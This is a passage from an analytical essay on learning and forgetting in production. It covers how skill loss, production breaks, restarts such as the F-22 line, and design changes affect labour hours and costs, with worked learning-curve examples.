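Levitt and colleagues fitted a similar equation to defects at the automobile plant. Weekly data gave a retention factor of 0.965 a week, and daily data gave 0.985 a day, which compounds to 0.927 over a five-day week. The plant appeared to lose between 3 and 7 percent of its experience every week, much faster than Lockheed did.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Allowing for forgetting raised the share of variation that the regression explained by only a little: less than 0.1 percentage points in the weekly data and 1.2 points in the daily data. The plant also had no slump comparable to Lockheed's, so the estimate depends mainly on how much improvement slowed later in the year. The two new variants of the car could also have slowed improvement, and their problems can show up as forgetting in a regression that leaves them out.

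Defects were also about 6 percent higher on Mondays than on any other day, as one would expect if workers forgot something over the weekend. But forgetting can explain only part of the increase, as Levitt and colleagues accept. With an exponent of about 0.3, losing even 7 percent of the plant's experience would increase defects by only about 2 percent.

A rapid loss would also be surprising if much of the know-how was stored outside the workers, as the second shift's strong start suggested. A relocated parts rack, for example, stays where it was put. But procedures can still lapse. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* covers 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of a carmaker and finds that forgetting affected the gains from them.

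### Leaving and getting out of practice

A single retention factor combines turnover, in which people leave and take their skills with them, and skill decay, in which those who stay get worse at tasks they seldom do. Researchers can rarely separate the two in factory data because hundreds of people contribute to each unit.

David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, avoided this problem by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi. They knew which paramedic had attended each patient and could reconstruct paramedics' careers from records of about 613,000 trauma calls between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers send the nearest available crew, so experienced paramedics do not systematically get the easier cases.

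At first David and Brachet treated each company as if they knew nothing about its individual workers, as Benkard had to. Companies retained about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next. The annual equivalent is between those for the L-1011 and the shipyards:

| Study | Estimated retention | Share left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 a month | 61% |
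| Earlier studies of shipyards and franchises | 0.75 to 0.85 a month | 3 to 14% |
| Levitt and colleagues, weekly data | 0.965 a week | 16% |
| Levitt and colleagues, daily data | 0.927 a week | 2% |
| David and Brachet, ambulance companies | 0.70 a quarter | 24% |

They then used separate retention factors for the experience of paramedics who stayed and those who left. The company kept 77 percent of past experience each quarter when a paramedic stayed, but only 37 percent when one left. When a paramedic with 100 calls' worth of experience leaves, the company loses 63 calls' worth within a quarter, 23 to skill decay and 40 to turnover. Allowing for the recent experience that a new recruit brings, David and Brachet attribute about 62 percent of forgetting to turnover.

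This split is uncertain because it varies with the controls used. It comes from the version of the analysis with the most controls, where turnover had nearly twice the effect of skill decay. In the version with the fewest, the two effects were about equal. Both were substantial in every version that compared companies with themselves over time.

The study also casts doubt on an easier test of turnover, which adds a firm's hiring and separation rates to the regression, as Thompson and other earlier researchers had done. When David and Brachet did this and allowed for differences between areas, the rates had no significant effect in the fullest version, probably because a separation rate counts a veteran and a beginner equally. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that turnover mattered little at the shipyards, but their measure may also have been too crude to detect an effect. Alternatively, if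 Thompson is right, there was very little forgetting for turnover to explain.

A factory probably keeps more of a departing worker's know-how than an ambulance service does, because a fitter has jigs, drawings and colleagues to rely on, while a paramedic works with one driver and makes many decisions alone. A high rate of forgetting also adds a lot of labour only where experience saves a lot of it, and experience made much less difference to the paramedics than to L-1011 production. Doubling a paramedic's experience shortened a call by about 2.5 percent, or just under a minute. At that rate, losing 30 percent of experience would add about half a minute to a 36-minute call. The same loss would raise labour hours on the L-1011 by about 25 percent, because its learning curve was much steeper.

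The distinction between turnover and skill decay matters most to managers, because measures against one can make the other worse. David and Brachet note that flexible schedules may persuade paramedics to stay but can leave longer gaps between calls. Each extra day without a trauma call added about a second to the next call. Benkard suggests that an aircraft manufacturer may benefit from keeping workers through a slump, even with too little work for them, or at least from arranging to rehire them. Keeping them on would prevent most of the loss from turnover, but their skills could still fade if they had no aircraft to build.

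## What it costs to stop and restart production

Keeping idle workers through a slump is expensive, so a buyer or manufacturer may prefer to close a line and reopen it later. To compare the two options, cost analysts have to estimate how many extra hours the reopened line will take, usually before the line closes. The standard method in American defence comes from George Anderlohr's 1969 article "What Production Breaks Cost". Anderlohr defined a production break as the time between finishing one contract and starting a follow-on order for identical units (Gillespie and Hamilton, 2011, *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method*).

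### Anderlohr's five elements

Anderlohr divided a plant's learning among its workers, its supervisors, the continuity of production (the layout of the line and the flow of work through it), its methods and its tooling. The analyst gives each element a weight, estimates what share of it the plant will lose, and adds up the results. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* gives this example for a six-month break:

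| Element | Weight | Share lost | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30% | 51% | 15.3% |
| Supervisors | 20% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Continuity of production | 20% | 50% | 10.0% |
| Tooling | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Methods | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| Total | 100% | | 30.9% |

Anderlohr's own example, which Birkler, Large and colleagues (1993) summarize in *Reconstituting a Production Capability*, also uses a six-month break. Three-quarters of the trained workers are still available, but they have lost a third of their skill, so the plant keeps 0.75 × 0.67, or about half, of what its workers had learned. The same goes for supervisors. The plant has dismantled its workstations, so it loses all continuity, but it still has 60 percent of its tools and 90 percent of its methods sheets. If the five factors are weighted equally, the total loss of learning is 50 percent.

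The two examples assume the same length of break but differ by 19 percentage points because they rest on different judgments. Gillespie and Hamilton consider the result accurate to one or two significant digits at most.

All five elements concern labour inside the plant. The method doesn't cover suppliers that have closed or electronic parts that are no longer made, so analysts have to estimate those costs separately.

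### The retrograde method

The next step is to convert the lost learning into hours. The method is called retrograde because it moves the restarted line back up its learning curve. Suppose a plant has built 100 aircraft on an 80 percent curve, starting with one that took 100,000 hours, and then loses 40 percent of its learning during a break.

1. Find the saving from learning so far. The hundredth aircraft took 22,700 hours, so the saving is 77,300.
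2. Take 40 percent of that saving, which is 30,900 hours.
3. Add the lost hours to what the next aircraft would have taken without a break, again about 22,700. The first aircraft after the restart takes about 53,600 hours.
4. Find the aircraft on the original curve that took that long. It is about number 7.
5. Continue down the original curve from there. Aircraft 101 takes as long as number 7 did, 102 as long as number 8, and so on.

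Gillespie and Hamilton combine these steps into one equation. If F is the number of the first unit after the break and L is the share of learning lost, the equivalent earlier unit is

X = [F^(−b) + L × (1 − (F − 1)^(−b))]^(−1/b)

The hours for the first unit cancel out, so the analyst needs only the slope, the number of units built and the estimated loss.

In this example, the break also increases the time needed to build the next 100 aircraft from about 2.01 million hours to 2.97 million, or by 48 percent. The plant has to build more than 90 aircraft before it gets back to 22,700 hours per aircraft.

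The 40 percent loss applies to the hours saved. The plant made most of that saving on its first few aircraft, so going back from aircraft 101 to number 7 is equivalent to losing about 93 percent of its experience stock. The effect is much smaller on a short run with a flatter curve. In Gillespie and Hamilton's example, a component on a 90 percent curve loses 29 percent of its learning after 15 units, and its hours rise 15 percent, from 6,561 to 7,540.

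Other methods apply the percentage loss to the number of units built instead of to the saving. In a US Air Force model from 1957, a six-month break is assumed to erase the experience from 40 percent of the units already built, so aircraft 101 would take as long to build as aircraft 60 had. The table compares several assumptions for the same 80 percent curve, including the L-1011 retention factor of 0.96 a month.

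| Assumption | Hours for aircraft 101 | Equivalent earlier aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 22,600 | 101 |
| Six months at the L-1011 retention factor | 24,600 | 78 |
| Six months, 40% of units lost (1957 model) | 26,800 | 60 |
| Six months, 30.9% of the saving lost (GAO's example) | 46,600 | 11 |
| 40% of the saving lost | 53,600 | 7 |

The estimated increase in hours after a break of the same length thus ranges from less than 10 percent to more than 100 percent. The L-1011 line never closed completely, so its retention factor may understate the loss from a full stop, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap.

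One measured case supports a low estimate of how much learning is lost during a break. Birkler and colleagues report that the US Army bought 838 AH-1G helicopters, stopped for 13 months, and then bought another 244, which cost 23.9 percent more on average than if production had continued. Under the retrograde method, losing only about 4 percent of the saving from learning would produce that increase if the helicopters followed an 80 percent curve, or about 8 percent if they followed an 85 percent curve. An analyst who had used GAO's figure of 30.9 percent for the loss would have badly overestimated the cost. The Army then used the same 23.9 percent increase to price a further order after a break of at least two years, without adjusting for the longer gap.

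### What happened when lines reopened

Birkler and colleagues at the RAND Corporation collected records from seven aircraft and missile programmes that had stopped and restarted, and plans for restarting four others. They treated each restart as a new production run, starting at unit 1, and compared its learning curve with the original. The figures below are averages, with the range of first-unit results in brackets.

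| Type of labour | Cases | Restart's first unit, as a share of the original first unit | Original progress ratio | Restart progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 10 | 52% (29–82%) | 80% | 88% |
| Quality assurance | 4 | 52% (35–74%) | 76% | 84% |
| Tooling | 3 | 40% (18–55%) | 69% | 74% |
| Engineering | 3 | 29% (6–53%) | 61% | 79% |

Two of the three cases for engineering and for tooling are estimates rather than measurements, made by Lockheed and its subcontractor LTV in proposals to restart the S-3, a Navy aircraft. The production figures are better evidence because they include several completed restarts.

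On average, the first aircraft off a reopened line took about half as much production labour as the first one ever built. A plant that had reached aircraft 100 on an 80 percent curve would therefore lose about 38 percent of its labour saving, close to the figure in the worked example. The loss looks much larger than on the Army's helicopters, and some of the difference may come from changes to the product. The C-5B transport, for example, had a new wing and some new cockpit electronics, so its workers were partly learning to build a different aircraft.

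Much of the rise in progress ratios after a restart comes from numbering the units from 1 again, rather than from slower learning. A plant that resumes at the equivalent of aircraft 7 has already made the easy early savings. If it continues down the same 80 percent curve, its first 100 restarted aircraft, measured from the first to the last, will look roughly like an 88 percent curve.

The production averages therefore allow a rough test of the retrograde method. If the original first aircraft took 100,000 hours and the first after the restart takes 52,000, an 88 percent curve puts the tenth restarted aircraft at about 34,000 hours and the hundredth at about 22,200. The retrograde method gives 40,500 and 22,200. It matches the averages at the hundredth aircraft but overestimates the hours soon after the restart, probably because people relearn a job faster than they first learned it. Hirschmann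 describes a similar pattern in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, where hours jump after a halt and then fall rapidly towards the old trend. Analysts call the resulting bump in the curve a "scallop".

Birkler and colleagues found no clear link between the length of the break and the recurring hours, the labour that goes into each unit. Manufacturers at a 1992 workshop agreed that any loss occurs in the first year or two of a break. A constant retention factor implies instead that the loss continues for as long as the line is closed. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but drawings, tools and procedures could well outlast workers' skills during a long break.

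The length of the break did matter once the researchers included one-time costs, such as setting up the tools again. For the C-5 and the S-3, the only programmes with separate figures, one-time labour at restart was between 5 and 11 percent of the original amount. The S-3 figures were forecasts.

These results apply to restarts under fairly good conditions, where the original manufacturer was still in business and could hire trained or trainable workers. The records also leave out materials, engines and avionics (an aircraft's electronics), so they are of little use for estimating the cost of replacing suppliers.

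Army ammunition plants, which stop and restart often, have faced several such problems at once. Their managers told Birkler and colleagues that they had found nobody who had ever run the line for a 16-inch projectile last made in the 1950s. Retraining the crew would solve that problem but not the others. Suppliers had gone out of business. Safety rules had changed, which could mean moving a whole line. Some technical data were out of date because workers had made changes under temporary waivers and never recorded them in the drawings.

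### Reopening the F-22 line

In 2009 the Department of Defense decided to end production of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, at 187 aircraft, and Congress asked what it would cost to keep the tools and restart production later. RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011) forecast the cost of building 75 more aircraft, in 2010 dollars. They would have averaged $183 million each if production had continued without a break, and $233 million each after a break of at least two and a half years. Reopening the line would add a one-time cost of $307 million.

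The higher price per aircraft adds about $3.7 billion over the 75 aircraft, 12 times the one-time cost. Some of that comes from relearning, which RAND assumed would not depend much on the length of the break. The rest comes from lost economies of scale, because the line would build only 5 aircraft in the first year and 10 in the second, instead of 20 a year from the start. The published totals do not separate the two effects.

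Production rate seems to matter for military aircraft. In *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues compared cost models for 68 US Air Force programmes and found that including the rate reduced a typical programme's median error by an average of 10 percent. An analyst who attributes the whole price increase after a restart to forgetting will therefore overstate its effect.

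Congress returned to the question in 2016, when a House committee asked for the cost of another 194 aircraft, as Fortune (2016) reported. The Air Force finished its study later that year, and TWZ (2018), a defence news site, obtained a copy. One-time costs had grown to $9.9 billion:

| One-time cost | RAND forecast, 75 aircraft (2010 dollars) | Air Force forecast, 194 aircraft (2016 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
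| Tooling | $74 million | $228 million |
| Rehiring and other personnel costs | $70 million | not listed separately |
| Requalifying suppliers, parts and materials | $134 million | $1,218 million |
| Redesigning four subsystems | not listed separately | $5,768 million |
| Other restart costs | $29 million | $1,156 million |
| Additional government costs | not listed separately | $1,498 million |
| Total | $307 million | $9,869 million |

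Obsolete parts account for most of the increase. The redesign would cover the radar and the engine, which were both out of production, and the aircraft's software. The Air Force also included a fourth subsystem as a placeholder in case something else needed replacing. Requalification, which means testing and approving suppliers and their products again, had become about nine times as expensive as RAND had forecast. Inflation and the larger order explain only a small part of that.

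Lost tooling was a minor problem. RAND had estimated that keeping every tool used only for production would cost $17 million, mainly for packing and transport, and then about $150,000 a year. About 95 percent of the F-22's production tooling was still available at the time of the Air Force study, but the factory space was gone or in use for other aircraft, such as the F-35. Keeping the tools avoided one large expense, but a restart was still unaffordable.

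The Air Force estimated that each new aircraft would cost about $216 million at the start of the run and $206 million at the end, a drop of only 5 percent over 194 aircraft. If relearning were a large part of the price, the price should fall more steeply as workers regained their skill. TWZ similarly objects that other major programmes expect much larger reductions, especially over the first batches. The small decline may reflect a crude estimate more than knowledge of how the line would perform. The study cost about $37,000 and relied heavily on RAND's earlier work.

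All these figures are forecasts, because nobody reopened the F-22 line. Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson publicly estimated that preparing the line would cost $7 billion to $10 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*. Inside Defense reported a total of about $50 billion for the 194 aircraft.

### The 737 MAX halt

Boeing's halt in 737 MAX production was much shorter, and it left the design and the factory in place. Regulators grounded the plane in March 2019 after two fatal crashes. Boeing stopped building it in January 2020 and restarted slowly in May. The company planned to move workers to other jobs during the halt instead of laying them off.

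Relearning should therefore have been modest. At the L-1011's retention factor, a four-month stop would leave 85 percent of the experience stock, which would raise hours per aircraft by about 5 percent on an 80 percent learning curve. This is only an illustration, because Boeing does not publish those hours.

Boeing's accounts do show a very large cost, but it came mostly from running below the normal production rate rather than from forgetting. In January 2020 the company forecast about $4 billion in "abnormal production costs", and it recorded about $2.6 billion of them that year. This accounting category covers the expense of running a factory well below its normal rate, such as wages and overheads that the reduced output cannot absorb.

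The halt in 737 MAX production left suppliers more exposed than Boeing. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020. A supplier that loses trained workers can delay an assembly line even if the line has kept its own workers. But the slow recovery in output does not measure the effect of the halt, because the pandemic reduced demand for airliners just as Boeing was preparing to restart.

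### The gap in submarine construction

For submarines, the concern was whether the industry would survive. Birkler and colleagues count 43 submarines that entered US Navy service in the 1980s, all from two shipyards, Electric Boat and Newport News. After the Cold War, the Navy ordered only one attack submarine from fiscal year 1992 through 1997. Large naval ships take four to five years to launch and about another year to become fully operational, so the yards still had earlier orders to finish. Work became scarce first for designers and the people who cut and form steel.

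In 1993, near the start of this gap, Birkler and colleagues thought that the main limits on restarting ship production were the yards and their trained staff. They also warned that past restarts might be a poor guide if an industry declined so far that a generation of skilled workers dispersed.

In 2025 the two yards were producing little more than one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, although the Navy had generally ordered two a year since 2011. Ordinary relearning after the 1990s gap cannot explain the shortfall, because the yards had by then delivered more than 20 submarines of the class, several times as many as they needed to relearn the work.

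The gap could still have had a lasting effect by shrinking the industry. A supplier that left in the 1990s may never have been replaced, and a yard that hired few apprentices then would have had fewer experienced supervisors 25 years later. Such losses of capacity would limit output even if each submarine took no more hours than before. The yards have also had to divide their workers and suppliers between these submarines and the much larger Columbia class, and the pandemic disrupted hiring and deliveries. Measurements show that output is low, but how much of this goes back to the 1990s is a matter of interpretation.

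### Who benefits from a high estimate

The people who know most about a production line often have a stake in its future. A manufacturer that wants continued orders has reason to predict a high cost of stopping. Once the line has closed, it may want to sell a restart, which gives it reason to predict that restarting will cost little. Lockheed's and LTV's figures for the S-3 came from restart proposals, so they may be too optimistic.

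According to Birkler and colleagues, government auditors in the 1970s challenged a shipbuilder's claim that each month of interruption had raised its costs by about 0.445 percent. When the auditors measured the loss in units of production instead, they found that the builder had lost a larger share of its learning in a 14-month gap than in a 22-month one. They concluded that most of the loss came early, and that the builder would never lose most of its learning because that learning was in documents about past problems and the scheduling of work.

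A model by Thomas Gilbride, a US Navy analyst, accounts for such incentives. It estimates a larger loss of learning when production restarts under a fixed-price contract after one that reimbursed costs, and a smaller loss when a fixed-price contract is followed by any other type. Gilbride reasoned that the type of contract affects management decisions and the number of hours a company then proposes, though the adjustment is small.

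Independent studies have some of the same problem because they rely on company data. In its briefing to the Air Force on the F-22, RAND (2008) used rates and cost factors that contractors had developed. Birkler and colleagues repeat Rockwell's estimate that storing the B-1A bomber's tools, which cost about $10 million, avoided about $1 billion in new tooling for the B-1B. The saving may well have been large, but the estimate comes from the company that made the decision.

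A high restart cost helped the Air Force, as the buyer, argue for leaving the F-22 line closed, just as a high shutdown cost helps a manufacturer argue for keeping a line open. The Air Force worried that new F-22s would compete with the F-35 for money, and TWZ suspected that the Air Force had settled on its conclusion before the study began.

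## How design changes and new variants set learning back

A design change can reduce a production line's efficiency even if the line never stops. Workers have to learn new tasks, and some of the old tools and procedures no longer fit. *Profit from the Learning Curve* lists model changes among the interruptions that can make hours rise in the middle of a contract. The size of the rise depends on how much of the work changes and how much the plant had learned about the old version.

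### Changed and unchanged tasks

The simplest estimate splits the work in two. Unchanged tasks keep their place on the learning curve, and changed tasks return to the start of their own. If a plant has built n units and a share s of the work is new, the hours for the next unit rise by about

increase = s × (n^b − 1)

The plant on an 80 percent curve needed 100,000 hours for its first aircraft and 22,700 for its hundredth. If engineers then redesign 10 percent of the work, the other 90 percent still takes about 20,400 hours on the next aircraft. The redesigned 10 percent, which had fallen from 10,000 hours to 2,270, takes 10,000 again. The next aircraft therefore needs about 30,400 hours, 34 percent more than without the change.

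The same change does more damage later in a run, because the plant has more learning to lose:

| Units built before the change | 5% of work new | 10% of work new | 30% of work new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% more hours | 11% | 33% |
| 100 | 17% | 34% | 102% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 82% | 247% |

These increases are for the first changed unit, and they shrink quickly after it. When 10 percent of the work changes after unit 100, hours per aircraft are 12 percent above the old trend by the tenth changed aircraft and 2.5 percent above it by the hundredth. They return to 22,700 at the 24th changed aircraft. Over the first 100 changed aircraft, the redesign adds about 126,000 hours, or 6 percent.

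The calculation ignores the experience that a welder brings to learning a new joint, which makes it too pessimistic. It also assumes that the change does not disturb the rest of the work, which is too optimistic.

### When a better design repays the setback

A redesign may also make the work easier. Suppose the new tasks need 20 percent less labour than the old ones did at the same point on their curve. On an 80 percent curve, that is worth exactly one doubling of output. The new tasks therefore catch up with the old ones at the hundredth changed aircraft, when the old design would have reached its two-hundredth. Recovering the extra hours spent up to then takes much longer:

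| Labour saved by the new design, at the same point on the curve | Changed units until hours match the old design | Changed units until the total hours break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 260 | about 1,800 |
| 20% | 100 | about 490 |
| 50% | about 13 | about 40 |

The share of the work that changes does not affect these figures, because it scales the loss and the saving equally. An earlier change breaks even much sooner. If the engineers make the 20 percent improvement after unit 20 instead of unit 100, the plant breaks even after fewer than 90 changed aircraft. An improvement that is well worth making early in a programme may therefore not be worth making later, when few aircraft remain to be built.

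The table includes only labour hours. Adding the cost of new tools and scrapped parts would delay the break-even point. But a change that makes an aircraft safer or wins an order may be worthwhile even if it never saves labour.

### The shortened L-1011

The best measurement of how much experience carries over between versions comes from the L-1011. The shortened L-1011-500 had two fewer doors than the standard aircraft, and a different cargo compartment and galley. Lockheed built both in the same plants, and in later years on a single line.

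Benkard gave each version its own stock of experience. Every aircraft added one unit to the stock for its own version and θ units to the stock for the other. Leaving out forgetting, the equation is

experience with the -500 = number of -500s built + θ × number of standard aircraft built

His preferred estimate of θ was 0.70, so the first -500 drew on 70 percent of the experience that another standard aircraft would have. With his exponent of 0.63, it needed 0.70^(−0.63), or 1.25, times as much labour as a standard one.

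Building both versions also keeps the hours per aircraft higher than building only one. If Lockheed had kept building them in equal numbers, each version would have had 85 percent of the experience it would have had if all the aircraft were of one version, so hours would have stayed about 11 percent higher. In practice, the -500 arrived late and made up only a fifth of production. In Benkard's simulations of a steady 20 aircraft a year, the actual mix of versions averages about 385,000 hours per aircraft, only 3 percent more than the standard version alone.

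Benkard interprets the estimate to mean that about 70 percent of production tasks overlapped, but it is safer to say that building a standard aircraft taught Lockheed about 70 percent as much about the -500 as building another -500 would have. Workers must have brought a good deal of skill to the tasks that did change. If Lockheed's surviving experience was equivalent to 50 aircraft, restarting 30 percent of the work from the beginning of so steep a curve would have more than quadrupled the hours. Restarting just over 2 percent would have been enough to produce the 25 percent increase.

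The estimate of carry-over is also less certain than Benkard's estimate of forgetting. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across his regressions, and it became too imprecise to rule out complete carry-over when he allowed for a separate shift in hours when the -500 arrived.

A new version can either reduce or increase the experience available for the old one. If it replaces the sale of a standard aircraft, the standard version loses 30 percent of a unit of experience. If it goes to an airline that would otherwise have bought from a competitor, the standard version gains 70 percent of a unit. Lockheed had reason to regret refusing to build one variant, an L-1011 with a General Electric engine instead of the Rolls-Royce one. *Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market* (Cabral and Kretschmer, 2001) recounts that United Airlines wanted this version. Lockheed declined, and in April 1968 United ordered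 the DC-10, which until then had won only one order. Lockheed later considered offering a Pratt & Whitney engine but postponed the plan indefinitely because installation and certification would have cost more than $100 million.

### New variants at the automobile plant

A new variant can also set back learning on the product already on the line, as happened at the automobile plant Levitt and colleagues studied. The plant began with one sedan, Model 1, and later added two variants on the same platform, each with some of its own parts and assembly procedures. Model 2 was a sedan sold under a different make, and Model 3 was a specialized version of Model 1.

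Model 2 started 17 weeks after Model 1, when defects on Model 1 had fallen by 85 percent. It began with far more defects than Model 1 had by then, but fewer than Model 1 had at its own start, and it caught up in four weeks. Model 3 started 13 weeks later and never caught up during the production year. Over the last 12 weeks it averaged about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for each of the others.

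Defects on the later variants fell by about 13 percent with each doubling of their own output, compared with roughly 19 percent for the whole plant. The smaller decline does not necessarily mean that the workers learned more slowly, because numbering the units from 1 makes the curve look flatter when workers already have relevant experience, as with restarted aircraft lines.

Levitt and colleagues estimate that defects on Model 1 were also almost 10 percent higher than expected during Model 2's five-week ramp-up, and almost 30 percent higher during Model 3's three-week ramp-up. The task-splitting calculation cannot explain these increases, because the work on Model 1 had not changed. They suggest that solving Model 3's problems took resources away from Model 1, the model most similar to it. Model 2's defects did not rise during Model 3's ramp-up, which makes a disturbance to the whole line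 less likely. But each estimate depends on a single launch lasting a few weeks, so any other problem in those weeks could be mistaken for an effect of the launch.

### Three fighters from one airframe

The F-35 fighter has three versions based on one airframe. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35B can land vertically and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. Sharing an airframe reduces development costs, but Bongers (2017), in *Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry*, argues that building three versions on one line slows learning. Bongers used prices from US defence budgets to estimate that the F-35A became about 9 percent cheaper with each doubling of output, compared with about 14 percent for both the F/A-18E/F and the F-22. At those rates, the hundredth F-35A costs 54 percent as much as the first, whereas the figure for the F/A-18E/F is 37 percent.

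Bongers's explanation is that alternating between versions repeatedly interrupts production of each one. If the versions differ a great deal, workers learn less and forget more.

The gap in learning rates is weak evidence for this. The F-35A estimate uses only eight or nine years of annual purchases. It is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero once Bongers adds either a time trend or the production rate, and with both, the price appears to rise with experience. The working paper describes data on 108 F-35As and the published version, *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, describes 135, but their coefficients are identical. Lockheed was also changing the aircraft's design during these years, which could have kept the price up even if it had built only one version.

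Incomplete carry-over of experience between versions would not by itself flatten the learning curve. If Lockheed builds one B or C for every two As, and each adds 70 percent as much experience with the A as another A would, its experience with the A is always 1.35 times the number of As built. On logarithmic scales, this shifts the line without changing its slope. Forgetting during the gaps between As is also unlikely to matter much. At the L-1011's retention factor, Lockheed would lose 4 percent of its experience stock even if it waited a whole month between As.

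Interference between versions is a more plausible cause, and the automobile plant provides some evidence for it. Bongers cites another case from Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who reported that building the MD-80 airliner on the same line as the older DC-9 greatly increased the DC-9's production cost. The two had the same fuselage cross-section but different wings and electronics. If the F-35's versions interfere with one another more as output grows, that could make its curve flatter, but the price data cannot show whether they do.

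Bongers also states that a shared airframe is cheaper overall if the saving in development cost exceeds the extra production cost from slower learning. Bongers concludes that a longer production run favours the shared airframe, but the inequality in the paper implies the opposite, because the development saving is fixed while the extra production cost grows with every aircraft.

The formula also treats separate designs as if they shared one learning curve, when each would have to start from its own first aircraft. Consider 1,000 aircraft in three equal groups, all with the same first-unit price. With Bongers's learning rates for the F-35A and the F/A-18E/F, the formula makes the shared design 61 percent more expensive to build than separate ones. The difference falls to 27 percent if each separate design starts its own curve. If the shared design also has the same learning rate as the others,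 it is 21 percent cheaper to build, before counting any saving in development. The case against shared airframes therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 9 percent estimate is right and whether the shared production line caused it.

### The Model T and the cost of a frozen design

A manufacturer can avoid these setbacks by freezing the design. Henry Ford kept the basic design of the Model T from 1908 until 1927. According to Invention & Technology's *Henry Ford's Big Flaw*, by 1914 his engineers had replaced stationary assembly with a moving line on which each worker did a single task. The price of the basic car fell from about $850 to under $300 by the mid-1920s. Learning was only one cause of this drop. Ford also built much larger factories and bought specialized machines, which were worth buying because the design was stable.

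In a 1974 *Harvard Business Review* article, summarized in AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*, William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne used the Model T to argue that the specialization that lowered Ford's costs also made the company less able to change its product. In the 1920s, buyers increasingly wanted comfortable closed cars, which General Motors offered and updated often. The Model T's light chassis was poorly suited to heavy closed bodies, and lower prices no longer made up for its age. Ford ended production in 1927 and closed its main factory for months to prepare for the Model A.

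Ford had therefore postponed much of the cost of changing the design, and then had to pay it all at once while its competitors continued to sell cars. Freezing the design may still have made sense at first, because the Model T sold extremely well for most of its life and frequent early redesigns might have kept the price too high for many of its buyers. A learning curve shows only how the cost of a product falls, so a manufacturer cannot use it to predict when customers will prefer a different product.

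### Wartime bombers

At the start of the Second World War, American aircraft manufacturers asked the government to freeze designs, because they could not set up mass production while the product kept changing. According to *The Production Record*, a chapter of a history of the US Army Air Forces, a freeze proved impossible. Combat revealed a need for more armour, guns or range, and aircraft bound for the desert needed different equipment from those bound for the Arctic.

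One solution was to introduce changes in batches. Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing* explains that manufacturers at first tried to make changes continuously, but nobody was sure what equipment each aircraft contained. They then built blocks of, say, 25 identical aircraft and saved most changes for the next block.

With batching, workers still have to learn changed tasks, but they learn a task only once even if engineers revise it several times between blocks. Planners also have time to prepare tools and parts, which should reduce the disturbance to unchanged work. But every aircraft in the current block leaves the factory without the latest improvements.

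The Army Air Forces also moved many changes off the production line. Factories built a "semi-frozen design" (General Aviation News, *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II*, 2020), and separate modification centres then altered the finished aircraft. The first centre opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Airlines ran many of the centres because the manufacturers were too busy. There were eventually 28, though not all at once, and at their peak they employed more than 45,000 people.

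This was an inefficient way to make any single change, because workers often had to take apart what the factory had just assembled. Vintage Aviation News' *Setting the Record Straight* calls the process wildly expensive and grossly wasteful of labour. A centre made each change only until the factory had built it into the production line, then moved on to newer changes. The arrangement made sense as long as the military's top priority was getting more aircraft. In the summer of 1944, once output met requirements, the Army Air Forces accepted the risk of delays and began moving more changes back to the assembly line.

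The modification centres also make the factories' learning curves harder to interpret. *The Production Record* reports that the labour needed to manufacture a B-17 at Seattle fell from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later. These figures cover manufacturing, including subcontracted work, but appear to leave out the centres. Modifying an aircraft took from a dozen hours to many hundreds, and heavy bombers needed the most. An extra 500 hours would have added less than 3 percent to the labour needed for a B-17 in early 1944, so the centres do not account for the fall. But if a factory's hours fall while a separate workforce takes on more of the changes, the factory's learning curve overstates how much labour the military saved on each aircraft ready for combat.

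### Standardized and changing reactors

Nuclear reactors offer a possible test outside vehicle manufacturing. France built most of its reactors in a few standard series, while American utilities ordered many different designs.

Repeating a design could cut costs substantially even in a short series. On a 90 percent curve, the tenth identical reactor costs about 30 percent less than the first. If 30 percent of the work is new on every reactor, the tenth costs only about 21 percent less.

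The evidence on construction costs is less specific. According to the literature review in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, a 1982 study by Martin Zimmerman found that nuclear plants became cheaper as a company gained experience, and as the whole industry did. This is evidence of learning, but not necessarily that standardization helped, because a company might have learned how to manage any large reactor project rather than how to build one particular design. Comparing France with the United States does not settle whether standardization lowered costs, because the two countries also differed in their regulators, their builders and how steadily they ordered reactors. Builders also cannot always keep a design fixed, because regulators may require safety changes during construction.

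## Digital design and slow ramp-ups: the Boeing 787, the F-35 and the T-7A

Builders of a new aircraft used to discover many design mistakes on the factory floor. A pipe might run through the space meant for a bracket, or the holes in two panels might not line up. Workers trimmed and redrilled the parts, engineers corrected the drawings, and the next aircraft took fewer hours to build. Some of the steep early fall in a learning curve came from correcting these mistakes. Since the 1990s, manufacturers have tried to remove them before production starts by modeling every part in three dimensions on a computer and assembling the aircraft on screen.

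The Boeing 777 airliner, which entered service in 1995, is a strong case for digital design. Boeing designed the whole aircraft on computers, aiming to halve the usual changes, errors and rework, and said it had beaten that target. By Boeing's account, the first 777 was within 0.023 inches of perfect alignment, while parts of earlier airliners were often half an inch out.

Such a model records the shape each part should have. The manufacturer still has to learn whether suppliers can make the parts to that shape, whether the finished structure behaves as engineers predicted, and how to get thousands of parts to the assembly line in the right order. The Boeing 787 airliner, the F-35 fighter and the T-7A training jet all began with more advanced digital tools than the 777 but fell years behind schedule.

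### The first 787

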